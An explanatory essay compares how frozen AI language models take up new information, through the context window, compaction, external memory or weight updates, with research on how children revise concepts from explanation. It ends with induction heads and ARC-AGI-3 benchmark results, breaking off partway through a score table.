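# Whether AI models trained once and then frozen can learn from explanation as children do

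## How a model is trained, frozen and used

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. A developer usually trains such a model, freezes it and then releases it to the public. Someone who explains a new idea to the released model can change its answers for the rest of the conversation, but this doesn't change the model itself. Children revise their concepts from what adults tell them and what they see. They do this slowly and make many mistakes, but the result can last for life. Whether a frozen model can do anything comparable depends a good deal on where an explanation goes after someone types it in.

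### From random numbers to a released model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful, as described in *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer.

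A language model predicts text by estimating which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. Given "The dog chased", the network produces a score for each candidate: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The results are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.22, so "cat" gets a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Real vocabularies have 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, but models produce long answers in the same way, one token at a time.

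Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, runs this calculation on existing text, where the true next token is known. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the true token. The penalty would be about 0.42 if that token were "cat" and about 2.31 if it were "car". The training program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over roughly 1 to 20 trillion tokens, by Krishnamurthy's figures. The network picks up facts about iron and mercury because they help it predict sentences about iron and mercury; nobody enters the facts one by one. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes such knowledge as a side effect of learning to predict text.

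A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions helpfully, so developers train it further. Fine-tuning trains the model on new data, typically a much smaller set, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For mathematics and programming, ordinary software can often check the answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which Krishnamurthy compares to an elastic band. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the model's weights.

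After training, the weights stop changing. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights behind an existing model name, and that an improved version gets a new name. People in the field call such a model frozen. Freezing the weights does not guarantee that a model will always behave the same way, because the software around it (which routes requests, applies safety filters and draws the next token) can still change. Anthropic acknowledges that such updates occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. If a familiar model begins to answer a little differently, the cause is probably not learning.

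Freezing also gives each model a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June of that year, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, so the data did not cover July or August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for one of the company's strongest models, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. A model's knowledge can be less reliable for the months just before its cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data up to July 2025, but its knowledge was most reliable only up to January of that year. One likely reason is that people go on writing about an event for months after it happens, and training data collected in the meantime includes only the first reports.

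Later models are trained on more recent text. The training data dates listed in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* range from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic used the newer text to train other models and did not update Opus 3.

### An explanation in the context window

Suppose a user tells a released model that an invented metal, Zorvathine, melts when cooled below −10 °C. The example comes from *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), which used made-up facts, most of them at odds with ordinary knowledge. Because nobody had written about Zorvathine before, a model is very unlikely to have learned the right answer in pretraining. The claim also contradicts what the model has learned about metals, which melt when heated.

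The researchers also wrote questions to test whether a learner can use the sentence or only repeat it. Saying what happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C takes little more than repetition. Explaining how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid requires turning the fact into an instruction to cool it. A harder question is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The learner has to recall that liquid nitrogen is extremely cold and conclude that the vessel would melt.

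The first place the user's sentence can go is the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the training data. Each time the user sends a message, the application resends the earlier conversation with the new message at the end, and the model predicts what follows. The sentence about Zorvathine still affects the tenth answer because it is still in the text.

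A frozen model's behaviour can still change during a conversation, often by a lot. The weights fix a function from text to probabilities, and a fixed function gives different outputs for different inputs. Krishnamurthy writes the probability of an answer y as p(y | P, x; θ), where x is the question, θ stands for the weights and P is the rest of the prompt. Adding the sentence about Zorvathine changes P but not θ. Researchers call the resulting change in behaviour in-context learning. A few worked examples can have the same effect as a statement. If the prompt shows several numbers next to their squares, a model will square the next one without being told to. O'Neill and colleagues report that a small open model answered 91 percent of the test questions about the invented facts acceptably with the fact in its prompt and 4 percent without it.

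The change lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context window. When the user opens a new conversation, the application starts a new window that contains nothing about Zorvathine. The lesson is gone because it was only ever in the text, and the network's weights never changed. Another person who asks the same model about the metal, even at the same moment, therefore gets a guess.

Text may drop out of the context window even within one conversation. Claude Fable 5.2 and related models have large windows of a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by Anthropic's estimate. But long documents and the output of software tools fill a window faster than chat does, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows, well before the window is full. Some chat applications drop the oldest messages when space runs out. Krishnamurthy distinguishes this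 loss from catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Losing text from the window does not change the weights, and the user can restore the text's effect by pasting it back in.

The more common remedy now is compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary or state so that work can continue. In the version Anthropic describes, when the window is nearly full, the application holds back the user's next message and asks the model to summarise the conversation so far. The application then replaces the history with the summary and sends the held message. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also gives developers the option of keeping the last few turns word for word and summarising only what came before.

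Whether the model retains the lesson about Zorvathine now depends on the summary. If the summary reads "the user described an unusual metal", it omits the temperature, and the model loses what it was taught. Users can check for this when they can see the summary, but the method in OpenAI's *Compaction* carries the state forward in an encrypted item that people cannot read.

### Notes outside the model

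A model can use an explanation after the conversation ends if the explanation is saved in external memory, which consists of notes, files or records that the model writes and later reads back into its context window. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one such system for developers. The model can ask to create, view, edit or delete files in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries out these requests on storage it controls. The model looks through the directory at the start of a new task. An automatic instruction tells it to record its progress as it works and to assume that it could lose its context window at any moment.

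The user explains Zorvathine on Tuesday, and the model saves a line about it to a file. On Thursday, in a new conversation, either the application puts that line into the context window before the user's first message or the model opens the file itself. The model then gives a sensible answer to the question about the liquid nitrogen vessel. Compaction could not do this, because it only keeps a single conversation going. But Thursday's step is still in-context learning, with the text coming from a file instead of the user.

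A product with a memory feature learns about its users in a way, but the model's weights need not change, though many people take the feature as a sign that the model itself has learned. Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model can consult, and compares the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. A fair test is to delete the note about Zorvathine and start a new conversation. If the model knows nothing of Zorvathine, the fact was stored only in the note. A company could also train a later model on what users have said, so a memory feature neither shows nor rules out a change to the weights. The same is true of web search and of retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. Krishnamurthy notes that retrieval leaves the weights unchanged.

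A note lasts until someone edits or deletes it, and Anthropic advises developers to delete files that have gone unread for a long time. The application's developer decides which users share a note. If each user has a separate directory, only the person who explained Zorvathine benefits. A firm could instead give all its staff one shared store, so that a single explanation, right or wrong, would turn up in everyone's conversations.

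### A change to the weights

The last place is the network itself. If a developer trains the model on text about Zorvathine and the training works, the model can answer without a note or any text about the metal in its window. The change lasts as long as that version stays in service, unless further training damages it. Unlike a lesson to a single child, it reaches everyone who uses the version, including people who never heard the explanation and might have objected to it. Some arrangements are narrower. Transformer reports that Google lets business customers attach a small set of extra trained weights to a frozen Gemini model, and these weights affect only the people whose requests run through them.

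At present most new knowledge gets into weights by periodic retraining: the developer gathers data, trains, tests the result and releases a new version. Developers can load an existing model and continue training it on new text, perhaps with some older text mixed in to limit forgetting. As a reader pointed out beneath the article, Transformer therefore overstates the work involved when it writes that retraining means training again on everything the old model had learned plus the new material. Either way, the developer, not the user who explained Zorvathine, decides whether the explanation goes into the training data, and the training happens long after the conversation has ended.

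Continual learning and online learning are often confused with retraining and with each other. Continual learning means improving over a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before. Online learning means updating after each item or small batch as it arrives. A system can do either without the other. For example, a network that adjusted its weights after every message would be learning online, but it would not be learning continually if the lesson about Zorvathine erased yesterday's lesson about something else.

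Krishnamurthy describes the opposite case, in which a developer keeps most of the weights fixed and trains a small added set on each new body of text. The training minimises the prediction error on the new text plus λ times a measure of how much the update disturbs what the model had already learned. A large λ protects old knowledge but makes new knowledge harder to absorb. Krishnamurthy says providers of deployed models run such updates centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation, so the learning can be continual but isn't online. Retraining doesn't guarantee either kind of learning, because a developer may build the new model from scratch and carry over nothing from the old one's use.

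The delay protects the model. If its weights changed whenever a user gave it feedback, Transformer observes, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it forget much of its original training. Researchers disagree about whether deployed models need to keep learning by changing their weights at all.

### Five questions for any learner

Transformer defines learning as a model updating its weights. By that definition, a frozen model cannot learn from an explanation, but only because of how the word is defined. Teachers judge whether a child has learned from an explanation by what the child can do afterward but could not do before. They can test a model the same way, wherever it stores the update.

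1. Does the learner take up an explanation after hearing it once or a few times?
2. Does it reach consequences that nobody stated? A learner who can recite the melting point of Zorvathine but would still pour liquid nitrogen into a Zorvathine flask has not got very far.
3. Does the new idea displace what conflicts with it? The learner should stop advising people to melt Zorvathine in a furnace.
4. Does the lesson last, and does other knowledge survive it? Zorvathine should still melt in the cold next month, and iron should still need heat.
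5. Does the learner resist a bad explanation? A learner who believed everything could do well on the other four questions, and Zorvathine is a strange enough metal that a sensible pupil might ask how anyone knows.

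## How children revise concepts from explanation and observation

A child who hears that the metal Zorvathine melts in the cold can store this as an odd exception without otherwise changing their idea of melting. Many explanations from adults are harder to absorb because they conflict with the concepts the child would use to understand them.

Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, describe conceptual change as revising knowledge at the level of individual concepts, such as the concept of life. Preschool children connect being alive with moving, so they say that the sun and clouds are alive and that plants and trees are not. Telling such a child that a cactus is alive adds a fact, but to work out why the cactus is alive and the cloud isn't, the child needs a different idea of life, in which living things take in energy to survive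 and reproduce. Children typically reach this idea by about age ten, once they know something about what the body's organs do. The concept of matter changes later still. Young children say that shadows are matter and that air isn't, because they can't see or hold air.

### The shape of the earth

Adults tell children that the earth is round, but the ground looks flat to them. Vosniadou (1989), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy*, reports early results from interviews with 60 children in the first, third and fifth grades of an American school. Some questions were factual, such as what shape the earth is and whether it moves. Others, which she called generative, required the child to work something out, such as whether you would ever reach the edge of the earth if you walked for many days.

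All but one of the first-graders called the earth round or a circle, yet 60 percent of the 6-year-olds and 20 percent of the 8-year-olds also said that it has an edge. Half of the 6-year-olds said that the earth moves, but only 20 percent used its movement to explain day and night. By the age of ten, all of them said that it moves, and 70 percent could use this to explain day and night. Children had similar trouble with gravity. Some thought that a man standing at the bottom of the globe would stay there but that a ball he dropped would fall away from the earth.

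Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, argued that many of these contradictions disappear if the child is picturing something other than a sphere. They identified five alternatives. Children seem to start with a flat earth, shaped like a rectangle or a disc, and then try to reconcile it with being told that the earth is round. Some picture a hollow sphere with people living on flat ground inside, some a flattened sphere that is round at the sides and flat where people stand, and some two earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one underfoot. No adult teaches children that they live inside a ball, so Vosniadou concluded that children built these models themselves by combining what they were told with what they already believed. On this account, a child accepts the real sphere only after giving up some deeper assumptions, such as that unsupported things always fall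 "down".

### Did the questions produce the models?

Psychologists including Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki have argued for about two decades that the blended earths come mostly from the interviews. "Earth" can mean the planet or the soil, and children who move between the two senses can seem confused when they aren't. The anthropologist Tim Ingold interprets one interview this way. A girl named Darcy agreed that the earth was not round when the interviewer used the word for the ground, then insisted that the earth was round, unlike the ground. Vosniadou and Brewer's scheme classifies her as believing in two earths, but Ingold thinks she was perfectly consistent.

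Early critics gave children globes or other models to look at and a fixed choice of answers, and found few signs that children thought the earth was flat or hollow. In reply, Vosniadou, Skopeliti and Ikospentaki questioned 72 first- and third-graders in Athens, some with open questions and some with fixed choices (*Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy*, 2004). The fixed choices produced more correct answers, but each child's answers were less consistent with one another. With open questions, most children again gave answers that fit one of a few mental models. The researchers argued that a child who sees a globe and a list of options can recognise the right answer without constructing it, and may never form a mental model.

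This is a reasonable objection to multiple choice, but it doesn't apply to what the critics did next. In 2009 Panagiotaki and colleagues kept the original questions but reworded them. Before asking about the earth's shape, for example, they told 6- and 7-year-olds to imagine looking at it from the window of a spaceship. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) report in *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle* that with the old wording, 31 percent of 42 children said the earth was round like a ball, and most of the rest said it was like a circle or disc. With the new wording, 91 percent of 85 children said it was like a ball.

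Nobes and colleagues also gave the original questions to 44 astronomers and astronomy students at observatories in Paris and Toulouse. Under Vosniadou and Brewer's scoring, at most 18 of the 42 who completed the drawings had a scientific model of the earth. More of them said that people live "only on the top" than "all around". One astronomer complained that anyone using the questionnaire would reach completely wrong conclusions about children. The result overstates the problem a little, because 24 of the astronomers correctly called the earth a flattened ball and were marked wrong. Few 6-year-olds would lose marks for that reason. The experiment with reworded questions is better evidence because it tested children.

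The critics propose instead that young children have no theory of the earth, only scraps of information picked up from adults, books and television. Straatemeier and colleagues (2008), in *Children's knowledge of the earth*, examined this with a written test that offered all the supposed models as options. They gave it to samples of 328 and 381 Dutch children and used a statistical method to group them by their pattern of answers. The groups did not match Vosniadou and Brewer's models. Older children's answers were more consistent than younger children's, as one would expect if children connect the scraps only once they understand the scientific account.

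It now seems unlikely that most young children hold a worked-out wrong theory of the earth. But the critics' own figures are consistent with the simpler observation that a child can say the earth is "round" without being able to use the idea. Even with the reworded questions, 21 of the 85 children said that a long walk in a straight line would take them to the end or edge of the earth, as did 17 of 42 with the old wording. None of the astronomers said so. Bad wording probably explains some of the children's mistakes, but the rest seem to be real mistakes about the earth.

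### Teaching five-year-olds why a beam balances

Interviews record what children already think. In *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance Through Primary and Secondary Sources*, Larsen, Venkadasalam and Ganea (2020) tried to change what children think about balance. They asked 102 five-year-olds to place pairs of blocks on a beam so that it would stay level. A beam balances when weight times distance from the middle is the same on both sides, so the heavier block has to be closer to the middle. Many young children place both blocks at equal distances whatever they weigh, which works only when the weights are equal.

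The researchers divided the children into three groups of 34. In one group, each child worked through examples on a real beam with an experimenter. The experimenter might hang one weight on the eighth hook, and the child would move two weights together along the other side until the beam balanced with them on the fourth hook. Children in another group heard a picture book with similar examples, such as a story about two friends on a seesaw. Both groups encountered anomalous evidence, or cases that the equal-distance rule gets wrong. They were also told that a heavier object pushes on the beam with more force, so it has to sit closer to the middle to balance a lighter one. Children in the third group either played with a beam without guidance or heard a book about plants.

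When the children tried new blocks afterwards, the experimenter held the beam still so that they couldn't learn from watching it tip. The number who placed every pair correctly rose from 5 to 12 in the group with the real beam and from 2 to 12 in the group with the book. In the comparison group it fell from 6 to 3. Taught children also got better at explaining their choices, by about two points on an eight-point scale. About half of them ended up treating equal and unequal pairs differently but still getting one kind wrong.

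Larsen and colleagues had expected children to learn more from the real beam than from the book, but they didn't. That is mildly encouraging for a learner that only gets text, although these children had presumably been lifting heavy and light things for years before the study. Both taught groups got examples and an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, 5-year-olds who saw the awkward cases without an explanation did not learn the rule. Larsen and colleagues did not retest the children in their own study, so we don't know how many still had the idea a week later.

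In *Embedding Scientific Explanations Into Storybooks Impacts Children's Scientific Discourse and Learning*, Leech, Haber and colleagues (2020) had 60 parents read a picture book about electricity with their 4- or 5-year-olds. One version explained the mechanism, for instance that electricity is a kind of energy that makes things light up or get hot. The other replaced those sentences with descriptions and comparisons. Pairs who had read about the mechanism were better at assembling a toy circuit together. The children themselves learned more only if they had also talked about the mechanism with their parent. Explanations in these experiments usually start a conversation with the child.

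### A picture book about natural selection

Natural selection is much harder to learn than balance. High-school students and undergraduates often think that giraffes grew long necks because they needed them, and their understanding improves only modestly even after long courses. Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues tried teaching natural selection to 61 children aged five to eight with a ten-page book that took ten minutes to read (*Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention*, 2014).

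The book was about pilosas, invented animals that eat insects with their trunks, which are wide in some pilosas and thin in others. The climate changes and the insects move into deep, narrow tunnels, where only thin trunks can reach them. Pilosas with thin trunks stay healthy and have more young, who inherit the thin trunks, while many of those with wide trunks die. After some generations nearly all pilosas have thin trunks. The children then explained the change in their own words, and nobody corrected them. They did the same for an unfamiliar animal, and 44 of them came back three months later to be tested on the pilosas and on another animal.

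The scoring required a child to know the basic facts, explain the change in terms of which animals survived, and never suggest that an individual animal had changed its body to suit its needs. The table gives the percentage of children who met all three requirements.

| Test | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the book, unfamiliar animal | 11 | 42 |
| Just after, pilosas | 54 | 90 |
| Just after, unfamiliar animal | 43 | 79 |
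| Three months later, pilosas | 43 | 87 |
| Three months later, unfamiliar animal | 43 | 87 |

The immediate effect was even larger in a second experiment, with 32 other children and a book about slower change over many generations. None of the younger children gave an acceptable explanation beforehand and 82 percent did afterwards, though only 51 percent could give one for a new animal. All of the older children gave an acceptable explanation for the pilosas.

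These results are impressive for ten minutes of reading, but Kelemen and colleagues had no comparison group that heard a different book, so part of the gain could come from answering similar questions twice. Only 21 of the younger children returned after three months, too few to rule out a fair amount of forgetting. Emmons, Smith and Kelemen (2016) also point out in *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation* that the work took place in a laboratory rather than a classroom.

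One reason 7-year-olds manage in ten minutes what undergraduates struggle with for a term is that the undergraduates face harder questions. Kelemen and colleagues add that children's rival ideas are still loose and unconnected at this age, so a coherent explanation has less to compete with. If they are right, some of what looks like conceptual change in these children is learning the correct explanation from the picture book before they have formed a wrong theory.

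### Whom children believe, and how they check

Children can't check the history of a species for themselves, and most can't check the shape of the earth. The psychologists Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig have argued that what trusted adults say is fundamental to learning about such things. But children don't take everything on trust. *Children require more evidence to revise beliefs under gradual perceptual change* (Stöttinger, Priewasser and Rafetseder, 2026) reviews experiments in which children as young as four took account of what another person had been able to see. In other experiments, children changed their minds more readily when the new evidence was strong and their first belief was weak, roughly in line with the rules of probability.

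Strange claims about ordinary objects are a good test because children can check them. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* (Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 4- to 7-year-olds looked at five Russian dolls and all said that the biggest was the heaviest. An adult then told some of them that the smallest was the heaviest and left the room. Those children tended to pick up the smallest and biggest dolls, but only the 6- and 7-year-olds picked up both at once, which is the quickest way to check the claim.

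Hermansen and colleagues presented 174 Norwegian children aged four to seven with four surprising claims, for example that the smallest of three rocks was much heavier than the others. The children said whether they believed each claim, how sure they were, and how they would find out. Older children were more likely to give a reason for their view and to propose a test that would settle the matter, such as comparing the weights of all three rocks. The researchers asked some of the children to explain why they felt sure or unsure, hoping this would lead to better tests, but it made no difference. In an exploratory analysis, children who could give a plausible reason did propose better tests, but this may only mean that some children are better at both.

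Children can also be slow to give up a belief when the evidence against it builds gradually. In one study, a drawing of a rabbit turned into a duck over fifteen steps, and children aged four to eight took longer than adults to report the duck. Stöttinger and colleagues set out to repeat this finding in new experiments with clearer drawings and simpler instructions, and children still needed more evidence than adults.

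### Old intuitions in educated adults

Andrew Shtulman and other researchers have found that after conceptual change, the old idea exists alongside the new one and still interferes with it. They call this explanatory coexistence. Psychologists used to think that conceptual change got rid of the old idea.

Young and Shtulman asked 142 children aged five to twelve to judge statements about life and matter as true or false. Science and intuition agreed on some statements ("bricks take up space") and conflicted on others ("air takes up space"). The children were 18.5 percentage points less accurate on the conflicting statements, and their correct answers took about a quarter of a second longer. After a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter, their accuracy on the conflicting statements in that subject rose by 9.4 points. They also answered conflicting statements faster, but the improvement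 was similar in the subject they hadn't studied, so it probably came from practice with the task. The lesson helped them choose the scientific answer but did not remove its conflict with intuition.

Children who did well on brain-teasers gained more from the lesson, even allowing for age. One teaser was "What do cows drink?", where the tempting answer is milk. Children who stop to question their first answer seem to get more out of an explanation that contradicts it.

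Adults' mistakes are stronger evidence than children's slower answers, which could arise because bacteria and gases are less familiar to children than rabbits and bricks. Young and Shtulman cite experiments in which undergraduates under time pressure made the same kinds of mistakes as preschoolers, calling moving things alive and plants not alive. Professional biologists also show signs of the conflict. People with Alzheimer's disease make these mistakes even with plenty of time, and they talk about movement when asked what life is.

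Vosniadou, whose earlier work described children gradually reinterpreting their first assumptions, also accepts that old and new ideas coexist. Kyriakopoulou and Vosniadou (2020) write that scientific ideas do not replace the first ones and that pupils have to learn to move flexibly between them. The setting can affect which idea children express. In a study by Giménez and Harris that Nobes and colleagues describe, 7- to 11-year-olds heard a story about a grandparent's death. When the story included a doctor, the children tended to say that the mind stops working at death, but when it included a priest, many said that some mental activity continues.

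### How far the comparison with models goes

By the time anyone explains balance to a 5-year-old, the child has spent years lifting things, dropping them and falling over, and already knows how a heavy object feels. A model trained only on text has just what people have written about weight. Many current models also train on images, but a picture of a seesaw doesn't convey the feeling of sitting on one. Children can also check an explanation by picking up an object, such as a doll. A model can run a comparable check only if its developer gives it tools or a robot body.

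Models, however, learn from far more language than children do. A child who heard 30,000 words every day would hear about 110 million in ten years. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, so even a modest training run contains thousands of times as much language. This makes some of the children's tests useless for models. A model has read many times that the earth is a sphere, and has probably read about the hollow-earth answers too, so a correct reply is little evidence of how it would learn something new. Researchers avoid this problem by testing models on invented things like Zorvathine, much as Kelemen and colleagues invented the pilosas.

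The experiments with children are also hard to compare with giving a model a single typed message. The children had pictures, several examples and an adult who kept asking "why?". Most came from fairly well-off families, and the groups were small. If a model learned less from one sentence than a child learned from ten minutes with a patient experimenter, that would not show that the model is worse at learning from explanation, because the child had more help.

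### The five questions for children

Children of about five to eight can learn a new explanation quickly. Ten minutes with a good picture book is enough for many of them if the book gives the reason as well as the fact, though plenty of others understand only part of the idea.

Children work out some consequences that nobody told them, and they get better at this with age. These experiments required a moderate amount of generalization. For instance, every animal in the natural selection tests had a trunk, beak or neck that it used to get food. Nobody asked the children to apply natural selection to camouflage or to bacteria that survive an antibiotic.

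The new idea can replace the old one in what a child says, but the child still keeps the old one. A child who had learned about Zorvathine would quite possibly still fall back on the furnace when in a hurry, and a metallurgist might too.

What children learn from a lesson can last at least three months, and learning it appears to do little damage to their other knowledge. After a lesson on life, the children in Young and Shtulman's experiment judged statements about matter as accurately as before, and they still got the easy statements about living things right. Few researchers test for this in children because it is so expected.

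Children are weakest at resisting bad explanations. Six- and seven-year-olds are starting to test odd claims when they can handle the evidence themselves, but for most of what they learn they depend on what other people tell them. Nobes and colleagues describe research in Burkina Faso, where storytellers, elders and parents tell children that the earth is flat and that the sun stays away at night because it quarrelled with the moon. The same children hear the scientific account at school. The two accounts interfere with each other, which can slow the children's acceptance of the scientific one.

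## Learning within a single session

A child who hears about pilosas has to store something in memory to answer questions about them later, but a frozen model that has read about Zorvathine can look back at the sentence each time it produces a word. During 2026, looking back in this way became enough for the strongest models to work out the rules of video games they had never seen.

### Attention and copying

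Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that relies on an operation called attention. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

For every token, a head computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The sum is a score, which is higher when the query and key match better. The head then converts the scores into proportions, just as the model converts word scores into probabilities, and blends the tokens' values in those proportions. Training fixes the rules for computing queries, keys and values, but the scores depend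 on the text. A fixed network can therefore pick up information that nobody had written down when its training ended.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a simple case of this in detail. An induction head continues a pattern. If B came after A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. Suppose a model splits "Zorvathine" into the tokens "Zor", "vath" and "ine". In an early layer, one head copies information about each token into the token after it, so "vath" now carries the information that "Zor" came just before. When "Zor" appears again, an induction head in a later layer searches for a token that came after "Zor", finds "vath" and raises its probability. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because "vath" and the second "Zor" start out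 with no information in common.

The same procedure works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised facts are no help. To find out whether these heads matter, researchers switch them off. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights predicted invented sequences no better than chance when their induction heads were switched off. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. These are small models, though, and for large ones Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads are responsible for most learning within a session.

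Copying the next piece of a name is far from using an explanation, but other attention heads do less literal jobs. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or concepts, which models use to translate words. When the researchers disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that pick up a task from examples, such as turning singular nouns into plurals. Some of these heads do not behave like induction heads on random tokens, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the two types of head as separate but correlated mechanisms.

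Heads like these could help a model answer a reworded question about Zorvathine. They don't fully explain how the model could work out what happens to the vessel of liquid nitrogen, which requires combining the user's sentence with a temperature learned in pretraining.

### Pretraining as practice in learning

Models learn induction heads during pretraining because text repeats itself. A name in the first paragraph of an article usually comes back in the third, and a network that can reuse it makes better predictions. So pretraining teaches a model facts about the world and also gives it practice at getting information from the document it is reading. OpenAI researchers called this meta-learning, or learning how to learn, when they introduced GPT-3 in 2020. Training changes the weights slowly over many documents and produces a network that adapts quickly within each one.

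Olsson and colleagues measured the second kind of learning by comparing a model's penalty on the 500th token of a text with its penalty on the 50th. The more the model benefits from what it has read, the further the later penalty falls below the earlier one. This ability improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too.

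Some researchers have proposed that in-context learning imitates gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training to lower the penalty for wrong predictions. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how this could work for linear regression. Each prompt contained pairs of numbers related by y = wx, followed by a new x whose y the network had to predict. The value of w was different in every prompt.

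A learner using gradient descent could fit y = wx by starting from w = 0 with the penalty ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)². One step of size η moves w to ηΣxᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a new x is ηΣyᵢ(xᵢx). A simplified attention head, which uses the raw scores without converting them into proportions, can compute this prediction with the old xᵢ as keys, the yᵢ as values and the new x as the query. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks about x = 3. With η = 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is the right answer. The network has in effect fitted w = 2 without changing its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such problems learned to compute nearly the same thing.

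The main objection is that those transformers were trained only on regression, whereas a chatbot learns from text and has more complicated attention. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi pointed out in 2023 that language models often change their answers when someone reorders the examples in a prompt, but reordering can't change the sum above. Deqing Fu and colleagues found that even on regression, transformers can converge on the answer faster than gradient descent, more like Newton's method. The regression result proves that a frozen network can contain a learning procedure, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a chatbot reads a sentence about an odd metal.

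### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built 135 small video games to test how much a model can learn within a single session, and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, space, physics and things that act with a purpose. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

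The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games, and each person got one attempt at a game they had never seen. A game went into the benchmark only if at least two people completed it, which is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Individual players often failed. The figures for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts. All 10 people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

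The benchmark scores action efficiency, meaning how few actions a player needs. The score for a level is roughly (h/a)², where a is the model's number of actions and h is the median number among people who completed that level. A model that takes twice the median gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times the median gets 1 percent. Models can earn a small bonus for using fewer actions than the median. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. Time spent thinking does not affect the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

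In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games by two slightly later models that did no better. They often identified that a key rotated an object but did not work out what the rotation was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules. Opus 4.7 won the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The next level required pushing shapes into place, and the model kept clicking. It had succeeded without understanding the rules, much as a child can correctly say that the earth is round and still expect to reach its edge.

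### What a model keeps between moves

A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize uses two. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning that the model writes before each move and compacts the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games, which the public can't see, at six levels of reasoning effort.

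| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
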